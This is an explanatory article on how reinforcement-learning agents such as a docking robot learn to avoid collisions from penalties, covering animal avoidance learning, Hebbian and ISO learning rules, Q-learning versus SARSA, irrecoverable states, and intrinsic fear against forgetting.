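# Learning to avoid harm from pain-like penalties: how avoidance is acquired and how large the penalty should be

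## Penalties, pain signals and how an agent learns from them

A small wheeled robot has to reach a charging dock. It has a bumper that closes a switch on contact and a sensor that measures the distance to whatever is ahead, but no rule about walls. It can still learn to steer around them if its programmers give it a negative number each time the bumper is pressed and a positive one when it reaches the dock. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this process, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions, in which situations, produce the highest total of a numerical signal.

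The idea of learning from penalties predates computers. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote in 1911 that when discomfort closely follows an animal's response to a situation, that response becomes less likely to recur in that situation, and that greater discomfort weakens it more. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing sketched a machine with a "pleasure-pain system". It filled gaps in its instructions with random, tentative entries, which a pleasure stimulus made permanent and a pain stimulus cancelled. Twenty years later Donald Michie and a colleague described BOXES, a controller that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart ran out of track.

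The robot's control program is called the agent, a system that chooses actions and changes its behaviour according to the feedback it receives. Everything else is the environment. Engineers usually count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including the robot's own wheels, motors and bumper. The reward is also external, even though a chip inside the robot may compute it, because an agent that could rewrite its own reward could cancel the penalty and keep hitting the wall.

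At each time step the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation. Here the state consists of the range reading, the robot's speed and the direction of the dock. The agent takes an action, such as turning left or driving forward, and one step later it receives a reward and a new state. The state has to contain everything about the past that matters for what happens next. A robot thirty centimetres from a wall can stop in time if it is moving slowly but not if it is moving fast, so a state without the speed would make a safe situation and a dangerous one look the same. The agent's policy is its rule, usually learned, for choosing an action in each state.

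The reward is a single number, and it may be negative. A penalty is a negative reward for an unwanted event, so a penalty of 5 means a reward of −5. A pain signal is a penalty or warning that the agent's own sensors produce on contact, under excessive force or after damage.

What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, meaning one run from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

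G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Suppose that the dock pays 10, a collision costs 5, every other step gives 0, and γ is 0.9. On the direct route the robot clips a chair leg on its second step and reaches the dock on its fourth. Its return is

0 + 0.9 × (−5) + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 10 = −4.5 + 7.29 = 2.79.

A detour around the chair takes six steps without a collision and returns 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.90. The detour is the better run, although it reaches the dock two steps later.

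A return belongs to a single run. The value of a state, or of an action in that state, is the return the agent expects from there on, averaged over chance outcomes, and it depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. If the chair stands in the way on half of all days, the direct route returns 2.79 on those days and 7.29 on the others. Setting out along it then has a value of 5.04, still below the detour's 5.90. The environment supplies rewards directly, but the agent has to estimate values from experience, and much of the work in reinforcement learning goes into estimating them well. These estimates are useful because they let the agent reject a step that carries no immediate penalty. Rolling towards the chair, for example, earns a reward of 0 but has a low value because of what tends to follow.

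The feedback shows how good the robot's action was, but not which action would have been better. If the robot receives a reward of −5 when turning left would have worked, it can only discover this by trying a left turn. An agent that starts with no knowledge of obstacles must therefore hit some of them before it can learn to avoid them.

### Nociception, pain, penalty and prohibition

The phrase "pain signal" covers different things that biologists and engineers have good reason to distinguish. Nociception is the detection of actual or threatened damage. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025) explains that in animals, specialised sensory neurons convert intense pressure, heat or chemical irritation into electrical signals, which travel to the spinal cord and on to the brain. Many of these signals never reach awareness; they make people shift their posture before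 anything hurts. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain, by contrast, as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" of the kind associated with actual or potential tissue damage, and adds that it cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone.

Sharkey (2025) rests much of her argument in *Could a robot feel pain?* on this distinction, and the medical evidence for it is good. Soldiers may not notice battle wounds at first, and amputees can feel pain in a limb that is gone. People with congenital analgesia, a rare genetic disorder, feel no pain and injure themselves repeatedly, partly because they do not guard and rest the part they have hurt. Their injuries show how much protection the pain system provides, but not how much of it depends on the feeling of pain rather than on the signal alone.

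Engineers who model penalties on pain are copying its protective function. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025), a review of computational models, treats the motivational side of pain as a punishment signal for assigning credit over time, which means working out which earlier choices led to the hurt so that behaviour can change to protect the body. A bumper penalty does the same job in the robot, so it is fair to call it "pain-like". According to Sharkey, work on building robots that feel pain has made limited progress and has concentrated on reflexes, with some learned associations, and she does not think any of these robots feel pain.

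A negative reward, for its part, is a term in a sum, and its minus sign carries less than it seems to. Take a robot that runs without end, with γ at 0.9, and add 5 to every reward it can receive. Every return rises by the same amount, 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so the ranking of the actions stays as it was and so does the best policy. Yet no step now brings a negative number: a collision gives 0 and an uneventful step gives 5. If the minus sign were what made a collision hurt, this bit of bookkeeping would have abolished the hurt and left the best behaviour untouched. (The trick fails where the robot can make an episode longer or shorter, since a longer run collects more of the added constant.)

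An essay on the website Reducing Suffering illustrates the opposite intuition by describing a pole-balancing program as a small creature with a pole on its back. A scientist punishes the creature mildly whenever the pole wobbles and massively when it tips too far, which correspond to rewards of −1 and −1000 in the program. One could set the same task with a reward of +1 for every step on which the pole stays up, and the story would then have no punishments in it. The essay also distinguishes learning from feeling. Changes to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, alter how much animals and people want a reward but often don't change how much they enjoy it, and people learn many skills without noticing. Its author still gives present-day learning programs a slight moral weight, because their algorithms resemble those of animal brains and a great many of them will run. The sign of the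 reward adds little support for that judgement.

Could behaviour settle the matter instead? The philosopher John Danaher holds that a robot which behaves roughly as a creature with moral status behaves should have the same status, and Jeff Sebo, also a philosopher, would have people err on the side of caution when they cannot tell whether a being is sentient. Sharkey replies that biologists ask for more than behaviour. They look for a nervous system that processes the signal centrally, for changes in breathing or heart rate, for the guarding of wounds, and for relief under painkillers. Trout that experimenters had injected with bee venom or vinegar behaved as though in distress, and stopped after a dose of morphine. (Some researchers still put the fish's behaviour down to reflexes.)

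Two further indicators she cites are a readiness to weigh a harm against other wants and a tendency to avoid places where harm occurred before. A robot with a collision penalty could show both, keeping away from the corner where it once hit something but going back if the reward for reaching the dock were large enough. In a fish, experimenters can check such behaviour against other evidence of pain, but in the robot it follows from a reward that somebody wrote, and it would look the same whether or not the robot felt anything. Sharkey goes further and doubts that a machine without a living body could ever feel pain, which Danaher would call a prejudice in favour of biology. Avoidance learning works the same way whether or not the machine can feel pain.

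Unlike all of these, a written prohibition such as "Never come within 20 centimetres of a wall" rules out certain movements before the first collision, however useful they might be. Someone has to foresee the danger and choose the distance, and they may choose badly. A robot 30 centimetres wide has only 15 centimetres to spare on each side of a 60-centimetre doorway, so this rule would keep it out of the next room. A penalty for contact specifies the bad outcome but lets the agent find its own route, and it may learn that the doorway is safe at low speed.

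Penalizing collisions fits the usual advice on designing rewards, which is to specify the goal and not how to reach it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. But the robot learns nothing from the penalty until it has hit something, and it will still collide with an obstacle if the reward on the far side is large enough. If the robot's software enforces a prohibition on collisions, a larger reward can't override it.

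### Two meanings of "negative reinforcement"

Writing about penalties in psychology and machine learning uses the term "negative reinforcement" in two nearly opposite senses. For psychologists in the tradition of B. F. Skinner, reinforcement always makes a behaviour more frequent. It is negative when the behaviour increases because it removes something unpleasant. A rat presses a bar more often once it has learned that the bar stops an electric shock, and a child picks up clothes to stop a parent's nagging. These psychologists call it punishment when something unpleasant follows a behaviour and the behaviour becomes rarer.

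Machine-learning writers tend to call reinforcement "negative" when the reward is a negative number. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems. In one condition, the models learned only from their wrong answers, each of which received a reward of −1. The training made those answers less probable, and the models improved. Skinner would have called this punishment. The paper's fuller name for the method, "negative sample reinforcement", is clearer because "negative" describes the sample, which is the wrong answer.

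The same penalty can both punish and negatively reinforce the robot's behaviour. Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 1 for every step it spends within 20 centimetres of a wall. Driving into that zone is punished, while backing out is negatively reinforced in Skinner's sense, because it ends something unpleasant and so becomes more frequent. The agent's calculation doesn't distinguish the two. It compares returns, and an action can improve the return by cutting short a run of penalties just as it can by producing a reward. This is probably why machine learning researchers no longer make the distinction, and why "penalty" and "punishment" are safer terms in that field than "negative reinforcement".

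### Timing and size

A penalty for collisions raises two problems, and most of the research on the method addresses one or the other. The first is that the penalty arrives after the harm, while the agent has to learn to act before it. BOXES received its failure signal after the pole had fallen, and the robot's bumper closes when the robot is already against the wall. Turning half a metre earlier would have helped, but the robot passed that point several steps before the collision, and the step it took there received a 0 rather than a penalty.

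The other problem is how large the signal should be, which can only be judged relative to the task's other rewards. Multiplying every reward in the chair example by ten, so that the dock gives 100 and a collision gives -50, also multiplies both returns by ten, and the detour remains the better route. Whether a penalty of 50 is severe or mild therefore depends on the reward for the task. But if the dock reward stays at 10 and the penalty is cut to 1, the direct route returns 6.39 even with the collision, while the detour returns 5.90, so an agent that learned this task perfectly would drive into the chair.

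## From collision reflex to avoidance at a distance

A robot can learn to turn before it hits a wall, without computing any returns. It needs a reflex that turns it away on contact and a way to link that reflex to its range-sensor readings at the time. After enough collisions, the readings alone trigger the turn. Because they rise before contact, the robot now turns before it collides.

Psychologists call this classical conditioning, and its terms go back to Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs. An unconditioned stimulus triggers a response without any learning, as food makes a dog salivate. A conditioned stimulus, such as the ticking of Pavlov's metronome, triggers much the same response only after it has repeatedly accompanied the food. For the robot, contact is the unconditioned stimulus, the range reading is the conditioned stimulus, and the response to both is a turn.

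### Three collisions in numbers

The simplest rule for making the connection carries the name of the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that the link between two nerve cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. In the robot it becomes

Δw = η × x × a

where x is the range reading, a is the activity of the unit that triggers the turn, and w is the weight, or strength, of the connection between them. The learning rate η sets how much the weight changes at a time.

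Suppose x rises from 0, when the nearest object is 50 centimetres away, to 1 at contact. The turning unit switches on (a = 1) when the bumper closes or when w × x reaches 0.5. Otherwise a is 0 and the weight does not change. The weight starts at 0, and η is 0.2.

At the first collision x and a both equal 1, so the weight rises to 0.2. On the next approach the reading can contribute at most 0.2, too little to trigger a turn, and the robot hits the wall again. That collision raises the weight to 0.4, which is still too little, and a third collision raises it to 0.6. On the fourth approach w × x reaches 0.5 when x is 0.83, about 8 centimetres from the wall, and the robot turns away without touching it.

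A real robot has several range sensors, each with its own weights, and separate units for left and right turns. A wall on the left produces high readings on that side and a reflex turn to the right, so the links from the left sensors to the right-turn unit grow. The designer doesn't have to specify how close the robot can safely get to a wall.

However, the plain rule has the flaw that it increases the weight even when the robot avoids a collision. When the robot turns at 8 centimetres, x and a are again both positive, so the weight rises to 0.77. The robot next turns at 17 centimetres, then at 22, and after about thirty such turns it turns at 40, although it has not touched anything since the third collision. By then it can no longer get through a doorway 60 centimetres wide.

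### Distributed adaptive control

Paul Verschure and two colleagues introduced a robot control system built on this kind of learning in 1992, under the name distributed adaptive control. In 2003 Verschure, Voegtlin and Douglas, in *Environmentally mediated synergy between perception and behaviour in mobile robots*, described a version with a corrected learning rule. For a single sensor it reads

Δw = η × a × (x − g × w × a)

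The product g × w × a is the predicted reading when the turning unit is active, where g is a fixed gain. The weight grows when the actual reading is above the predicted one and shrinks when it is below. With g at 0, the rule reduces to the plain Hebbian rule. With g at 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the robot needs four collisions instead of three before it turns at a distance, at first about 8 centimetres. Over further approaches, that distance settles at about 15 centimetres, where the actual and predicted readings match.

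This rule belongs to the middle of three layers. The reactive layer below it steers the robot by reflex away from collisions and towards targets, and drives it forward when there is neither. The contextual layer above it stores sequences of readings and actions that ended at a target, and repeats the actions when similar readings return. It switches on only once the expected readings have come close enough to the actual ones.

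Verschure and colleagues tested the system on simulated robots that had to find as many targets as possible with as few collisions as possible. They ran 1,000 robots with the contextual layer enabled and 1,000 with it disabled, from random starting positions. For 2,000 time steps, the targets gave off a signal that the reflexes could follow. They gave off no signal for the next 5,000 steps, and then the cycle repeated.

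In both groups, the number of targets found per collision rose as the adaptive layer learned to avoid obstacles. From the start of the second cycle, the robots with the contextual layer did much better than the others. The paper plots this ratio but gives no numerical values. The later gain is weak evidence of better avoidance, because the ratio also rises when a robot finds more targets but hits just as many walls.

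Verschure and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the robots spread their time over the available positions. A perfectly even spread would score 15.4, and the shortest circuit of the targets would score 11.2. Over a million steps, robots without the contextual layer scored 15.1, a small shortfall that the researchers attributed to the robots' avoiding obstacles. Robots with the contextual layer scored 14.2 because they kept to routes that had worked before. On these routes they also met a narrower range of sensor readings, which made the readings easier to learn. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers froze the adaptive layer's weights partway through.

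They then repeated the task with a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. Its infrared sensors detected collisions, and its camera supplied the conditioned stimuli, which were the yellow of the surrounding wall and coloured patches on the floor. Without the contextual layer, the robot learned to treat yellow as a warning and stopped hitting the wall, but it mostly travelled along the edge and reached the lit target areas by chance. With the layer enabled, it used the patches to find its way back to the lights. Yellow worked as a warning because it regularly filled the camera's view when the robot hit the wall, although the colour has no natural connection with distance.

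### What the association cannot learn

In *Learning in Artificial Life* (2000), Terry Stewart rebuilt distributed adaptive control in the engine of the computer game *Quake 2* and compared it with classical conditioning in animals. The system learned to use one stimulus to predict another but did not show extinction, the fading of a conditioned response when the conditioned stimulus keeps appearing without the unconditioned one. A dog conditioned to salivate at the sound of a metronome eventually stops if the sound keeps coming without food, but Stewart's robot could not lose an association that was no longer valid.

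Under the plain Hebbian rule, the robot would keep turning away even if the wall were replaced with a curtain it could push through. The range reading would be the same, and each turn would strengthen the link that caused it, because the rule doesn't account for the absence of a bumper signal.

The rule in the 2003 version solves only part of the problem. It can lower a weight when a sensor reads less than the network predicts while the turning unit is active. If the yellow paint wore off the walls, for example, the link from yellow to turning would weaken each time a collision or some other cue made the robot turn. But the curtain produces the reading the network predicts, so the weight doesn't change and the robot keeps avoiding a harmless object.

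Stewart also found that the system could only associate large values of one sensor with large values of another. The learning rule multiplies by x, so a reading near 0 adds almost nothing to the weight. A sensor that faces the floor gives a high reading on solid ground and a reading near 0 at the top of a staircase. A robot that fell down the stairs would learn almost nothing from that low reading. An engineer could add an inverted copy of the sensor's signal, but would have to foresee that low readings might signal danger.

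### Learning which turn to suppress

The built-in reflex is also a limitation, because its designer has to know where each bumper is, and the robot learns when to turn but never how. Chang and Gaudiano (1998) made both criticisms of early work on distributed adaptive control in *Application of biological learning theories to mobile robot avoidance and approach behaviors*. Their own model, based on a theory Stephen Grossberg published in 1971, has no reflex turn. Instead, the robot learns to suppress whatever turn it was making when it hit something.

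A row of units represents rates of turning, from hard left through straight ahead to hard right, and the most active unit steers the robot. If the robot has a destination, the units for that direction become active. A collision switches on another unit, which represents fear. While this unit is on, the active range sensors form links to it, so they can later switch it on before contact. They also form inhibitory links to the turn in progress and, more weakly, to similar turns. When a similar pattern of readings returns, the inhibitory links suppress the turns that led to the collision, which is punishment in the psychologists' sense, and the robot steers to one side of the obstacle.

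Chang and Gaudiano trained a Khepera robot by keeping its turning rate constant until it hit something, then switching to another rate. At intervals they stopped the learning and let the robot drive for 500 steps. Before training, it ran into an obstacle and stayed there, so nearly all 500 steps counted as collisions. After 50 training collisions, virtually none did. The Pioneer 1, a larger robot about 45 centimetres long, learned with the same network after about 60 collisions. Chang and Gaudiano did not have to describe either robot's shape or sensor positions, but they did have to invert the Pioneer's sonar readings, which are small for near objects, so that a large value meant a close object on both robots.

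The Pioneer made more gradual turns than the Khepera because its sonar works over several feet, whereas the Khepera's infrared sensors detected nothing beyond about three centimetres. However much a robot learns, it cannot turn away from an obstacle before its sensors detect it. Fifty collisions probably do little damage to a robot the size of a Khepera, but they could wreck a heavy or fast machine.

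### ISO learning and the unnecessary reflex

Porr (2003), in *Sequence-Learning in a Self-Referential Closed-Loop Behavioural System*, kept the reflex but made learning depend on the order of events. The method is called isotropic sequence order learning, or ISO learning, and "isotropic" means that the rule treats every input alike. Its starting point is that a reflex, like a collision penalty, always comes too late. The rule is

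dw/dt = μ × u × v′

Here u is the sensor signal after a filter has stretched it into a wave that outlasts the signal, v is the motor output, v′ is the output's rate of change, and μ is a small learning rate. If the range signal comes shortly before the bump, its wave is still high when the reflex makes the output rise, and the weight grows. If the signal comes after the bump, its wave coincides with a falling output, and the weight shrinks. The Hebbian rule worked only if the range reading was still high at contact, but this rule works even if the range signal ends shortly before contact.

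Once the learned turn prevents the bump, the only thing driving the motor is the range signal's own contribution, w × u. The total change in the weight over one approach is then

μ × w × ∫ u × u′ dt = μ × w × ½ (u²_end − u²_start) = 0

because the wave begins and ends at 0. Learning therefore stops when the reflex falls silent, and the turning distance doesn't creep outwards as it did under the plain Hebbian rule. The calculation assumes that the weight barely changes during a single approach. In Porr's simulations the weight levelled off at a low learning rate but kept growing at a rate ten times higher.

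Porr also tried the method on a real robot with three bump sensors and two range finders that responded at about 15 centimetres. In a 2.4 by 2 metre arena with three obstacles, the robot at first hit things repeatedly and got trapped. In the run that the thesis describes in detail, the last collision came 85 seconds after the start, and from then on the robot curved smoothly around the obstacles. The weights still drifted a little, because a wall approached at an angle sets off one range finder before the other and the rule learns that order too. The reflex kept its full strength throughout, so it could still respond to any obstacle that the range finders missed.

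The robot learned to avoid collisions in every run that was long enough, but not always by steering. Sometimes it stopped in front of an obstacle or rocked slightly back and forth. Porr points out that this is fully compatible with the goal of avoiding obstacles. Standing still kept the bumpers from being triggered as well as steering did, and the robot had no dock to reach and no penalty for each step.

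### The avoidance puzzle

ISO learning does not produce extinction either. Whether the robot faces a curtain or a wall, it gets no signal from its bumper if it turns away in time, so the weight doesn't change. This is mostly convenient for an engineer, because the robot doesn't forget how to avoid walls once it has become good at avoiding them. The same persistence in animals puzzled psychologists for decades.

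The Russian physiologist Vladimir Bekhterev trained dogs to flex a leg at a signal that had come before an electric shock. Early psychologists took this for a conditioned reflex like salivation. But Pavlov's dogs received food whether or not they salivated, whereas in avoidance experiments the response cancels the shock, as Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) emphasise in *Avoidance learning*. A dog that always flexes its leg therefore always experiences the signal without the shock, which should make the response fade through extinction. Yet animals often keep responding for a long time.

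The movement is hard to explain as an action that the dog repeats because of its consequences, since the consequence is that nothing happens. *Safety out of control*, a review of research on dopamine and defence, calls the absence of an aversive event "a ubiquitous condition". A dog goes without shocks for most of its life, so it is unclear why the absence of a shock should reward one particular movement.

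In 1947 the American psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer offered an answer that became known as two-factor theory. The first factor is classical conditioning, by which a tone that comes before a shock makes the animal afraid. The second is what Skinner called negative reinforcement. When the animal ends the tone or gets away from it, its fear subsides, and the relief makes it more likely to repeat the action. On Mowrer's account, the dog is escaping from the tone, and avoiding the shock is a by-product. The dog is therefore rewarded by the relief it feels rather than by the absence of a shock.

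If fear drives the response, the response should stop when the fear does. Richard Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump a barrier at the sound of a buzzer, then played the buzzer repeatedly without shock, a procedure that normally reduces fear. According to Krypotos and colleagues, the dogs went on jumping long after the experimenters had permanently switched off the shock device. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, defends Mowrer's theory by arguing that fear is a central state or an expectation and need not show in outward behaviour. This defence also makes the theory harder to test.

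Rats can also learn to avoid shocks that arrive at regular intervals with no warning signal, so they have no tone to escape from. The usual answer, which is more convincing here, is that the passage of time can become a conditioned stimulus, so fear rises as the next shock approaches and falls after the rat responds.

The psychologist Robert Bolles raised a different objection. In the wild, an animal's first encounter with a predator may kill it, so an animal that had to learn avoidance from painful experience would often not survive to use it. Bolles argued that when animals acquire an avoidance response quickly, it is usually because the response is already one of their innate defences. People can also learn to avoid something by watching others or listening to a warning, but none of the robots in this section could do either.

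### Safety as a better outcome than expected

Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning divide learning into two parts, much as Mowrer did. The critic learns the value of each state, and the actor learns which action to prefer there. Both learn from the temporal-difference error, the gap between how things turn out and what the critic predicted. Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues (2008), in *A temporal difference account of avoidance learning*, applied this kind of learning to the puzzle of avoidance.

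Suppose a shock carries a penalty of 5 and, for simplicity, delay makes no difference. After several shocks, the critic gives the tone a value of −5. Then the dog happens to jump the barrier after the tone, and no shock follows. The outcome is 0, which is 5 better than the critic predicted, so the actor's preference for jumping grows. At other times the critic predicts no shock, so the absence of one doesn't change the actor's preferences.

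Each successful jump raises the critic's estimate for the tone, so the next jump produces a smaller positive prediction error. Eventually the tone's value is close to 0 and jumping produces no error. The preference for jumping then neither strengthens nor weakens, so the dog keeps jumping. In Mowrer's account, the dog must be afraid each time for jumping to bring relief, whereas in the actor-critic account fear is needed only during learning, which fits what Solomon's dogs did.

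Some of the evidence for this division comes from drugs that block D2, a receptor for dopamine, which is thought to carry the error signal in the brain. Animals given these drugs can still learn that a tone predicts a shock, but they are worse at learning the response that avoids it. The drugs therefore seem to impair the actor but not the critic. However, they also interfere with innate defences and seem to make rats freeze more after a shock, so some of the impairment may have little to do with learning.

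*Safety out of control* criticises actor-critic accounts for largely ignoring those innate defences, which can work against what the animal needs to learn. In one experiment, squirrel monkeys reacted to a shock by pulling at the leash on their collar, and apparently could not stop even though pulling brought the next shock sooner. The accounts also have no settled way to represent whether an animal can control what happens to it. Dogs that had received inescapable shocks in one place were later slow to avoid or escape shocks elsewhere, even though they could now do so. A more recent model, in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, partly addresses the first criticism by adding a fear system that biases an ordinary reinforcement learner towards withdrawal.

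Once the danger has passed, continuing to jump wastes effort. If the effort of each jump carries a penalty of 0.2, a dog that always jumps will come to value the tone at −0.2. If it stays put one day and receives no shock, the outcome is 0.2 better than expected, and staying becomes a little more attractive. Avoidance can fade in this way, but the speed depends on how often the dog stays put, and a well-trained dog hardly ever does.

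Psychotherapists deal with the same difficulty. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient who avoided coffee shops because she believed that everyone in them was very well dressed and would mock her looks. Her avoidance kept her from finding out otherwise. As part of her therapy, she stood outside one for an hour, saw that people were mostly wearing casual clothes, and then found the courage to start going in. Models of such learning indicate that avoidance can greatly slow the loss of a mistaken belief but cannot make the belief stronger. The robot at the curtain could correct its mistake by occasionally driving forward, slowly enough that hitting a wall would not damage it.

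## How a collision penalty reaches earlier decisions

In the actor-critic account of avoidance, the tone comes just before the shock, so the critic has only one bad prediction to learn. A robot heading for a wall passes through many states before contact, and the penalty has to influence what it does in the early ones. Temporal-difference learning achieves this by correcting the value of each state towards the value of the state that follows it. After every step it computes

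V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

where s is the state the robot has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, r is the reward for the step and α is the learning rate. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error.

Suppose the robot drives down a corridor from cell 5 toward cell 1, one cell per step. Driving ahead from cell 1 causes a collision, which carries a penalty of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9, all values start at 0 and, to keep the arithmetic short, α is 1. For now the robot can only drive ahead, so every episode ends in a collision.

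The first collision lowers only the value of cell 1, to −1, because the next cell was still worth 0 when the robot left each of the other cells. On the second run the robot moves from cell 2 into a cell now worth −1, so cell 2 falls to 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. The third run lowers cell 3 to −0.81, the fourth lowers cell 4 to −0.73 and the fifth lowers cell 5 to −0.66. After five collisions, cell 5 has a negative value even though it is five cells from the wall and the robot has never received a penalty there. With α at 0.5, the penalty would still reach one more cell per run, but each update would move a value only halfway to its target.

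### Q-learning and SARSA

Now let the robot choose. In every cell it can drive ahead or turn, and turning ends the episode with a reward of 0. It needs a separate value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a). Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, learns these values with the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The "max" is the value of the best action in the next state, whichever action the robot takes there. In cell 1, driving ahead is worth −1 and turning is worth 0. The value of driving ahead from cell 2 is therefore 0.9 × max(−1, 0) = 0, and the penalty does not spread beyond cell 1. This is correct, because a robot that always acts perfectly can drive on from cell 2 and still turn in cell 1, so it loses nothing by going right up to the wall.

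An agent that is still learning sometimes has to try actions that look worse than others. Under a common scheme called ε-greedy, it picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated value. With two actions and ε at 0.1, the robot in cell 1 drives into the wall one time in twenty.

SARSA, a method that Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994, takes these experiments into account. In place of the best next action it uses the one the robot actually takes, and its name spells out the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. Averaged over many runs, the value of driving ahead from cell 2 becomes

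0.9 × [0.05 × (−1) + 0.95 × 0] = −0.045.

Turning in cell 2 is worth 0, so the robot learns to turn there. The same calculation for cell 3 gives about −0.002, so the penalty's effect shrinks quickly from cell to cell when the robot nearly always turns in time.

A value of −0.045 can still change the route. Suppose turning in cell 1 earns 0.03 because it puts the robot on a shorter path. Q-learning then values driving ahead from cell 2 at 0.027, so the robot goes on to cell 1. SARSA values the same move at −0.019, so the robot turns early. SARSA is an on-policy method, which means it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random moves. Q-learning is off-policy, which means it learns the value of the best policy while the agent follows another.

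The standard demonstration is a grid with a cliff between the start and the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Q-learning finds the shortest route, along the edge, and the agent occasionally falls off because it still makes random moves. SARSA finds a longer route further from the edge and collects more reward during training. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reproduces this difference with an exploration rate (ε) of 0.3 and a learning rate of 1, and reports that the difference is less robust at lower learning rates.

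The extra distance need not last, because it allows for the agent's random moves and shrinks as they become rarer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that SARSA converges to the same values as Q-learning if the random moves gradually die out while the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Q-learning's shorter route may well be better for a robot that learns in a simulator and then stops exploring. If the robot learns among real furniture, SARSA's caution reduces collisions during learning, when they are most likely.

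Q-learning ignores randomness in the agent's choices but accounts for randomness in the world. If the wheels skid on one turn in twenty in cell 1 and the robot hits the wall, turning there is worth −0.05, and driving ahead from cell 2 is worth −0.045 even under Q-learning. But the robot can learn these values only if the skids happen during training. If it trains in a simulator with perfect wheels, it will learn to pass closer to walls than is safe with real ones.

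### When it is too late to brake

So far the robot has been able to turn on the spot, which a heavy or fast machine cannot do. Suppose that at full speed the first command to turn only slows the robot, and it rolls on for one more cell before it can change direction. If it enters cell 1 at full speed, it will hit the wall whatever it does, so both actions there are worth −1. Even under Q-learning, which uses the value of the better action, driving ahead at full speed from cell 2 is now worth −0.9, while braking there is worth 0. As long as the state includes the speed, the robot can learn the last point at which braking works without anyone calculating its stopping distance.

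Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a safety violation but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. Their example is a car that has not yet touched a pedestrian but is too close, and going too fast, to stop. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a vehicle travelling at 80 kilometres an hour, one metre from the kerb, cannot avoid a collision even with maximum braking. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if the agent is certain to reach an unsafe state within k steps. Cell 1 at full speed is 1-irrecoverable, and on a slippery floor cell 2 might also be irrecoverable. The engineer only has to mark the unsafe states, because the way the machine moves determines which others are irrecoverable.

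The longer a robot takes to stop, the less a collision penalty influences the last decision that could prevent the crash, because discounting shrinks the penalty at every step in between. If the robot needs twenty steps to stop and the discount factor is 0.9, a penalty of 1 counts for only 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, when it should start braking, and a modest reward for speed could outweigh that. Thomas and colleagues derive a minimum penalty that grows with this number of steps.

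Thomas and colleagues' method also reduces the number of real accidents needed to carry the penalty back to earlier decisions. The agent learns a model of how its body moves and uses it to simulate the next ten steps from states it has visited. Whenever the simulated robot falls over or breaks some other safety condition, the penalty lowers the values of the states that led there. In tests on four simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid, the method earned returns similar to or higher than those of several methods without such a model, with a fraction of the safety violations, though it didn't eliminate them. The paper's safety proof relies on the worst of several predictions, but the tested program used the average because the worst case seemed to make the agent too cautious to explore.

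### How neural networks generalise and forget

A table can describe the corridor with ten numbers, two for each cell. But a robot with a camera and several range finders hardly ever receives exactly the same readings twice, so engineers replace the table with a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the readings. The network uses the same weights for all readings, so a collision with one obstacle also lowers the estimates for similar readings elsewhere. A robot that has hit a chair leg may then avoid a table leg it has never touched, if the two produce similar readings.

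Sharing weights also makes the network forget. A deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network, usually stores recent experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. As the robot gets better at avoiding walls, it adds fewer collisions to the buffer, and the old ones eventually drop out. From then on the network trains only on safe driving, and its estimates for driving into a wall can drift upwards until the robot does so again. In a table, by contrast, the −1 for driving ahead from cell 1 doesn't change until the robot next takes that action.

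Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first circulated in 2016). They ask the reader to imagine a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember that it shouldn't. They argue that large penalties don't solve the problem, because a penalty of any size stops having an effect once the examples of collisions have left the replay buffer. In their tests, an on-policy method related to SARSA also failed, and replaying failures more often didn't help.

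A bigger buffer postpones the loss, but one that is too big can make learning worse. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) measured forgetting in Q-learning with buffers of different sizes. Small buffers led to high and unstable forgetting, while intermediate sizes gave the best results for both forgetting and task performance.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues added a second network to predict danger. When a catastrophe happens, the program puts the last few states before it into a "danger" store and the earlier states of that episode into a "safe" store. The number of states that count as dangerous is called the fear radius. The second network trains on batches drawn half from each store and learns to estimate F(s), the probability that state s will soon lead to a catastrophe. Because catastrophes are rare, the danger store can keep every example. The value that Q-learning aims for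 then becomes

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

where λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the added penalty.

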